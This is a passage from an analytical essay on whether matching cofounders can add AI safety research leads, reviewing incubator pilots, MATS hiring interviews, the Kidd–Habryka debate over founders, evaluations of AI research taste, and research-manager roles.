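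In either version, the founders had to guess how they would have fared without the programme, and having just spent months on it, they had reason to believe it was worthwhile. They may be right, since a first grant or an introduction to a funder can save a lot of time. But their estimate covers the whole programme, not just the matching. Of the four founders whose praise Catalyze quotes, only Mehta mentions matching, while all four credit the contacts or advisers they gained.

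At the end of the first phase, 66% of participants said that their time had been at least three times as valuable as whatever they would otherwise have done. By the end of the second, 85% said so, but much of the rise may be due to less satisfied participants leaving. If 13 of 20 participants gave the high rating after the first phase and five of the other seven then left, the share would rise to 13 in 15, or 87%, without anyone changing their mind.

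The pilot's contribution to research leadership is harder to judge. About seven of the 11 organisations planned technical work on aligning, testing or controlling AI. The others included a maker of tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware and a group that protects whistleblowers. Several founders had already done AI safety research, so the programme may have taught them more about running an organisation than about choosing a research question. Jai Dhyani, the founder of Luthien, said he had begun with no idea how to build a company or a non-profit. Luthien had one founder and had raised the most money of the three organisations whose funding Catalyze reported.

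Catalyze allowed two years for good research, a period that ends in early 2027. Its 2025 accounts of the pilot don't list publications by the 11 organisations or identify which have closed. A useful follow-up would include, for each organisation, whether it is still active, what it has published, and whether its founders met through Catalyze.

### Other AI safety incubators

Some incubators have struggled to form lasting cofounder pairs. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran from April 2020 to May 2021, tried to help people start organisations that would benefit the long-term future. It closed largely because one founder left for another job, another chose graduate school, and the third did not want to continue alone. They also had doubts about the project's value, and say that some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more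 promising.

Its main trial was a ten-week fellowship for ten people, who averaged 16 hours a week. Some formed pairs. Seven groups then pitched for money, so at least four of them were probably one person working alone. Funders made three offers, but Leung and her colleagues counted only one person as funded, and he was working alone. They advised future programmes to ask for more hours and prioritise cofounder matching. That may be good advice, but their fellowship did not test it, because the fellows chose whether to pair up.

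The project also tried starting with ideas. The team picked 15, looked for a respected adviser for each, and approached 50 possible founders, of whom about 12 applied. An adviser assessed candidates for only one idea. Some advisers lost interest, and some ideas needed more development or more help than the project could offer. As with the alignment data company, people were willing to consider someone else's idea, but the ideas were not ready.

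BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, tried a much shorter format in 2025. It brought seven people to its London office for five days, hoping to form at least one pair of cofounders. On the first day, BlueDot concluded that none of them would start something together, and blamed itself for not choosing people who might fit. The participants also thought they had signed up for a course, and learned only after arriving that the week would be more like an incubator. The week still led to a startup, Exona, which, according to BlueDot's *Announcing incubator week v2*, received a £50,000 grant.

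Small groups can fail in this way even if matching works. Seven people make 21 possible pairs. If each pair independently had a 5% chance of being a good fit, about a third of such groups would contain no good pair. A group of 20 makes 190 pairs and would almost certainly contain several good ones. Catalyze gave a similar reason for not wanting to cut its cohort from 20 to 16. One group of seven is therefore very weak evidence about how often strangers can work together, though it can reveal a mistake in the design, such as recruiting people for one purpose and using them for another.

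BlueDot has since largely stopped trying to match strangers during the week. BlueDot's *Incubator Week* asks applicants to bring a friend, colleague or existing cofounder, and only occasionally accepts people who apply alone. It tells people without a cofounder that they have probably already met the right person, but it also keeps a database for finding one. BlueDot reports that 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. It does not say how many came as pairs, and a few large grants could account for most of the money. The new format gives people who already know each other a trial project, which the six candidates in 2022 would probably have found more useful than their questionnaire.

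In 2024 Entrepreneur First also ran a programme, led by Clifford, for founders who wanted to build companies that would make a future with powerful AI go well. He called it def/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", meaning faster development of technology that protects people from serious risks. According to Microsoft, these risks included pandemics, cybercrime and nuclear threats as well as AI. Entrepreneur First does not appear to have published how many pairs formed in the programme or how many lasted.

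These programmes' results are hard to add together. TamperSec, which makes the tamper-proof boxes, had support from both def/acc and Catalyze, so each could fairly include it in its results, but adding their totals would count it twice. It would not add a matched pair to either total, because it still had only one founder when Catalyze Impact introduced it after the pilot.

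## Whether pairing could add alignment research leads

Matching would help alignment research most if many people lacked only one of the abilities a lead needs and could find a partner who had it. As in the two-skill model, pairing cannot supply an ability that nearly everyone lacks. The most direct evidence about which abilities are scarce comes from the 23 interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025.

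### What organisations say they lack

John Teichman interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, so an organisation with money to hire may still be unable to grow. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need very little supervision. This keeps leads scarce because it excludes some people who might have become leads with help. Research taste, the ability to spot promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, seemed to be the hardest skill to develop.

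Employers trusted a candidate most when they, or a researcher whose judgement they knew, had worked with that person. They learned much less from credentials, interviews or even publications. In a trial project, applicants gain this first-hand knowledge of each other, but another applicant's recommendation may mean little to an employer, so programme staff with a reputation in the field would have to watch the work too.

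Some interviewees said that even three-month fellowships were too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. An eight-week cohort would be shorter still. It might show independence sooner, because a pair of founders has no supervisor, but it would not show whether their research direction was any good.

MATS sorts researchers into three types, which yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, defined after 31 earlier interviews:

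- Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and open up new lines of research.
- Iterators are strong experimenters who learn quickly from each result and push an existing line of research forward.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are at their best managing people and projects.

A research lead is usually a Connector or an experienced Iterator who also has some of an Amplifier's skills. In a later discussion of the 2025 interviews, their author said that most organisations start from one Connector with a new agenda, and that everyone else iterates. If so, the typical founding team in this field has one person with the idea and others who help carry it out. Cofounder matching usually aims for a more equal arrangement.

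Employers rarely look for Connectors. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) that nobody hires them, because anyone good at this work is already well known and probably running something. But low demand from employers doesn't mean the field has enough Connectors. One reader told yams and colleagues that asking existing organisations how many they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most of the technical organisations in the 2025 interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments.

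Teichman described his findings as interview impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also chose whom to interview, and it trains researchers for many of these employers, so it has some interest in hearing that they need more researchers. MATS had also not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. In the 2024 work, Yams and colleagues tested the common claim that a lack of research leadership holds the field back and found it only partly true. It applied mainly to mid-sized organisations, and even those often needed people skills more than new ideas. That is encouraging for pairing, because a generalist could bring people skills.

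### Which parts of the job a partner can take over

The founder of a research group has to choose directions, run projects, supervise people and raise money. A team lead at an existing organisation can often leave fundraising to others, so a few people who could not found a group alone may already be capable leads.

A partner can do much of the fundraising, including finding suitable funders, preparing budgets and writing reports. This could matter a great deal. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and they are too busy to pursue every promising opportunity. A clear proposal saves them time, but they are still deciding whether to fund the research, so even a partner who is good at fundraising can't do much for a weak research idea.

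Some of the skill of running projects is also transferable. A generalist can hire staff, arrange computing, keep to a schedule and notice when someone is stuck. But deciding whether a strange experimental result is a bug or a discovery requires understanding the research.

Supervision combines technical guidance with support for the person. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Google divides these jobs between research managers and people managers, since it is very hard to hire someone who excels at both. A research group gains more from this division when its juniors are more independent. Suppose a lead has 20 hours a week for supervision, and each junior needs three hours of research guidance and two hours of other support. The lead can supervise four juniors alone, or six with a partner who provides the other support. If the juniors can design their own next experiments and need only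 one hour of research guidance, the lead can supervise six alone and up to 20 with a partner. The partner therefore adds two juniors in the first case and up to 14 in the second. Yams and colleagues' estimate, that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, falls between the two.

Choosing directions is the hardest part to hand over. A generalist can ask useful questions about a plan but can seldom tell whether it is the right one. Another researcher can help more. According to yams and colleagues, Connectors develop their ideas by regularly debating them with others in the field.

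A little evidence suggests that such debate helps. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in another pair only 53% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Part of the rise must come from leaving out the less confident preferences, and people can agree on a bad proposal. Still, some disagreements arose because one person had misread the text, which any attentive partner could catch.

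Working as equals may be difficult, though. Several growing organisations told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision tended to be less willing to compromise. A generalist who founds a group with such a person may need to give them the final say on research.

### An example with 20 applicants

In a hypothetical programme with 20 applicants, four could lead a research group alone. Six have good research judgement but can't organise a group, and ten can organise a group but lack research judgement. Without pairing, the programme would produce four groups.

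Pairing each of the six researchers with an organiser could add six groups, for a total of ten. If half of those pairs fail, seven groups remain. The four able leaders should not pair with each other, because that would turn four groups into two. They could instead work with the four remaining organisers, which would keep the total at ten.

The result depends mainly on how many people have research judgement. The right-hand column below shows what happens if only two applicants have research judgement but can't organise, and 14 can only organise.

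| What happens | Groups if six have research judgement only | Groups if two have research judgement only |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pairs up | 4 | 4 |
| Researchers pair with organisers, and every pair works | 10 | 6 |
| Researchers pair with organisers, and half the pairs fail | 7 | 5 |
| Every pair works, but the four able leaders pair with each other | 8 | 4 |

With only two such researchers, a programme that let its strongest people team up would end with the same number of groups as if it had paired nobody. If half of its researcher–organiser pairs then failed, it would have only three groups. Recruiting more organisers wouldn't help in either case, because organisers already outnumber the researchers they could work with.

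Two able leaders might still do better work together, since each could test the other's ideas. The field would gain only if a joint group were worth more than two separate ones, which is possible if a few groups produce most of the valuable research. But leaders of separate groups might get much of the same benefit by meeting every week to criticise each other's plans, which would take little time.

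Counting ten groups would also overstate what the programme had added, because the six researchers might otherwise have joined existing teams, which would now have to do without them. The new groups would also be fragile, because neither partner could lead without the other. If research pairs broke up as often as the startup pairs in Carta's data, one or two of the six would lose a founder within four years.

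The example also assumes that staff know who has good research judgement. Experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are good, so staff could easily pair an organiser with someone who only seems to have good judgement. A startup with this problem would soon notice that nobody was buying its product, but a research group might continue for years, paying salaries and training juniors in an unproductive direction, and still count as one of the ten.

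Nobody knows which column is closer to reality. Yams and colleagues thought in 2024 that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, who had ideas but might not be able to refine them or lead. People who want to set a research direction may therefore far outnumber those who can do it well.

### The argument over founders

Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, argues that the field gives researchers more status, and often better pay, than people who start organisations. He reports that mentor applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. He wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger within eight years and thinks founders and training programmes are the main constraint.

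At 1.25-fold a year, the field would grow about sixfold in eight years. Growing tenfold in that time would take 1.33-fold a year, only slightly faster. Growing hundredfold would take 1.78-fold a year, about as fast as fellowship applications have been growing. But the gap between applications and working researchers doesn't show that a lack of founders is the cause, because the same gap would appear if many of the new applicants were unsuitable, or if existing organisations had jobs but nobody to supervise new staff. Kidd calls many of his claims "hot takes" and notes that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest.

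Oliver Habryka wrote a long critical reply to Kidd's essay. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared. Habryka agreed that many more people should found organisations but thought the essay's arguments were weak. He wrote that anyone who simply wants the field to grow could join a large organisation that already absorbs a lot of talent. He also thought rapid growth would fill the field with people who try to get past its selection processes, making good candidates harder to recognise.

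Habryka's main concern was that AI safety groups get no market feedback, whereas a startup with a bad plan loses customers. He therefore thought their founders needed their own well-developed understanding of the problem, and should demonstrate it by publishing their ideas or by spending a substantial period with a mentor who has done so. He expected that encouraging young people to found AI safety organisations would mostly produce companies selling loosely safety-related training environments to large AI labs.

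Kidd replied that founders can develop their ideas without publishing research, though he added that the founders of research organisations should often be leading papers. He knew of only two companies from the AI safety community of the kind Habryka feared, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. He also said that standards at MATS had risen and that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Habryka answered that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process. Because the falling rate is consistent with both views, a better test would be to ask experienced researchers to judge what fellows had done several years after MATS, without knowing which year each had attended.

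In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, a researcher who mentors for MATS, said he was happy for people with little AI safety experience to team up with someone who had a lot, but he struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced and competent cofounder. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research startups, and said that pairing strong operational and technical people was a good way to start many organisations. Kidd and his critics therefore disagree less about research groups than their exchange might suggest. A generalist could help found a research group, but two generalists should not start one on their own.

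Zurek looked for published material on AI safety hiring from about the past three years and found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders overall. She knew of no incubator that had reported a shortage of promising founders. She noticed that incubators and funders usually want founders with credibility, which people mostly earn through research. A programme that selected for the same credibility would turn away many of the organisers it needed for its pairs.

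### AI as the missing partner

If AI could do half of a lead's job, some applicants would not need a human partner, and the number of groups would depend on which half it did. In the example, an AI that could organise a research group would let the six researchers lead alone, giving ten groups without any pairing. An AI that had good research judgement but could not organise a group would let the ten organisers lead alone, giving 14 groups.

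AI already does well at one part of research judgement, which is choosing experiments once somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment it wanted, a separate AI wrote and ran the code, and the model used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt on each task, drawn from 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same AI coder.

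The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A researcher who has a good question but is slow at designing experiments could therefore already get a lot of help from AI.

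Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by how original they were. None contained a major component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may have rewarded clever combinations of known methods. The models were more clearly weak at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

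Alignment research often lacks the clear scores that these tasks provided. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also favored the experts, who could see their scores. Still, an AI partner may be less useful when nobody can define success exactly.

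TasteVal does not test whether models can pick problems worth solving, but Baig and colleagues came closer with the proposals they collected. They selected 92 pairs on which researchers had expressed a strong and confident preference, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. On the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, which is more like choosing a direction, it agreed 69% of the time.

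These figures have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and several stronger models have appeared since. They also measure agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would score badly. For now, they give an organiser little reason to let an AI choose a group's direction.

An organiser would also struggle to tell when the AI was wrong. Teichman's interviewees noticed something similar in programming, where senior engineers spotted and corrected badly designed AI code, while juniors tended to accept it. AI may therefore help the six researchers in the example more than the ten organisers. That would reduce the need for pairing without adding many people who can choose a direction.

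### Apprenticeships and research managers

An apprenticeship under an experienced lead develops research judgement more directly than pairing does, because the apprentice can watch the lead choose between ideas and get regular criticism of her own ideas. But it takes up the time of leads, who are already scarce. If a lead spends a fifth of her time for two years on each apprentice, and one apprentice in three becomes a lead, each new lead takes 1.2 years of an existing lead's time. That is worthwhile if the new lead works in the field for a decade, but not if the field needs results within a year or two.

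MATS is the nearest large example. According to Zurek, it reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded AI safety organisations. MATS mainly provides mentors, not cofounders, so founders can emerge without a matching programme. It is unclear how many would have become founders without MATS. Yams and colleagues wrote that choosing applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there" is more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch, so selection could explain much of MATS's success.

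An organiser could also join an existing lead as a research manager. MATS's job advert *Research Manager* describes someone who talks to researchers and their mentors about what a project needs, gives feedback on papers and makes sure there is a solid plan for finishing the work. MATS fellows estimate that their research managers help them get 18% more done on average. For a manager who supports six fellows, that is about one extra fellow's work. But the fellows are guessing how much they would have done without a manager, and they may be too generous to someone they like.

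This arrangement is less risky than founding a group together. If the two people don't get on, the manager can move to another team and the research continues. It also makes use of organisers who have no suitable research partner. With only two unpaired researchers among the 20 applicants, 12 of the 14 organisers would have no partner, and several of them might do more good by helping established leads supervise more juniors. Zurek reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, and that a good one doesn't need to be a great researcher.

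Pairing has an advantage over research management and apprenticeship when a researcher wants to pursue a question that no existing lead is working on. A research manager can expand an existing group, and an apprentice will often continue her mentor's work, but neither arrangement is much help to someone whose idea doesn't fit any current group. If that person has good judgement but can't run an organisation, she may need a cofounder. A programme could look for such people first and then recruit a partner for each, instead of admitting equal numbers of researchers and generalists and hoping they match.
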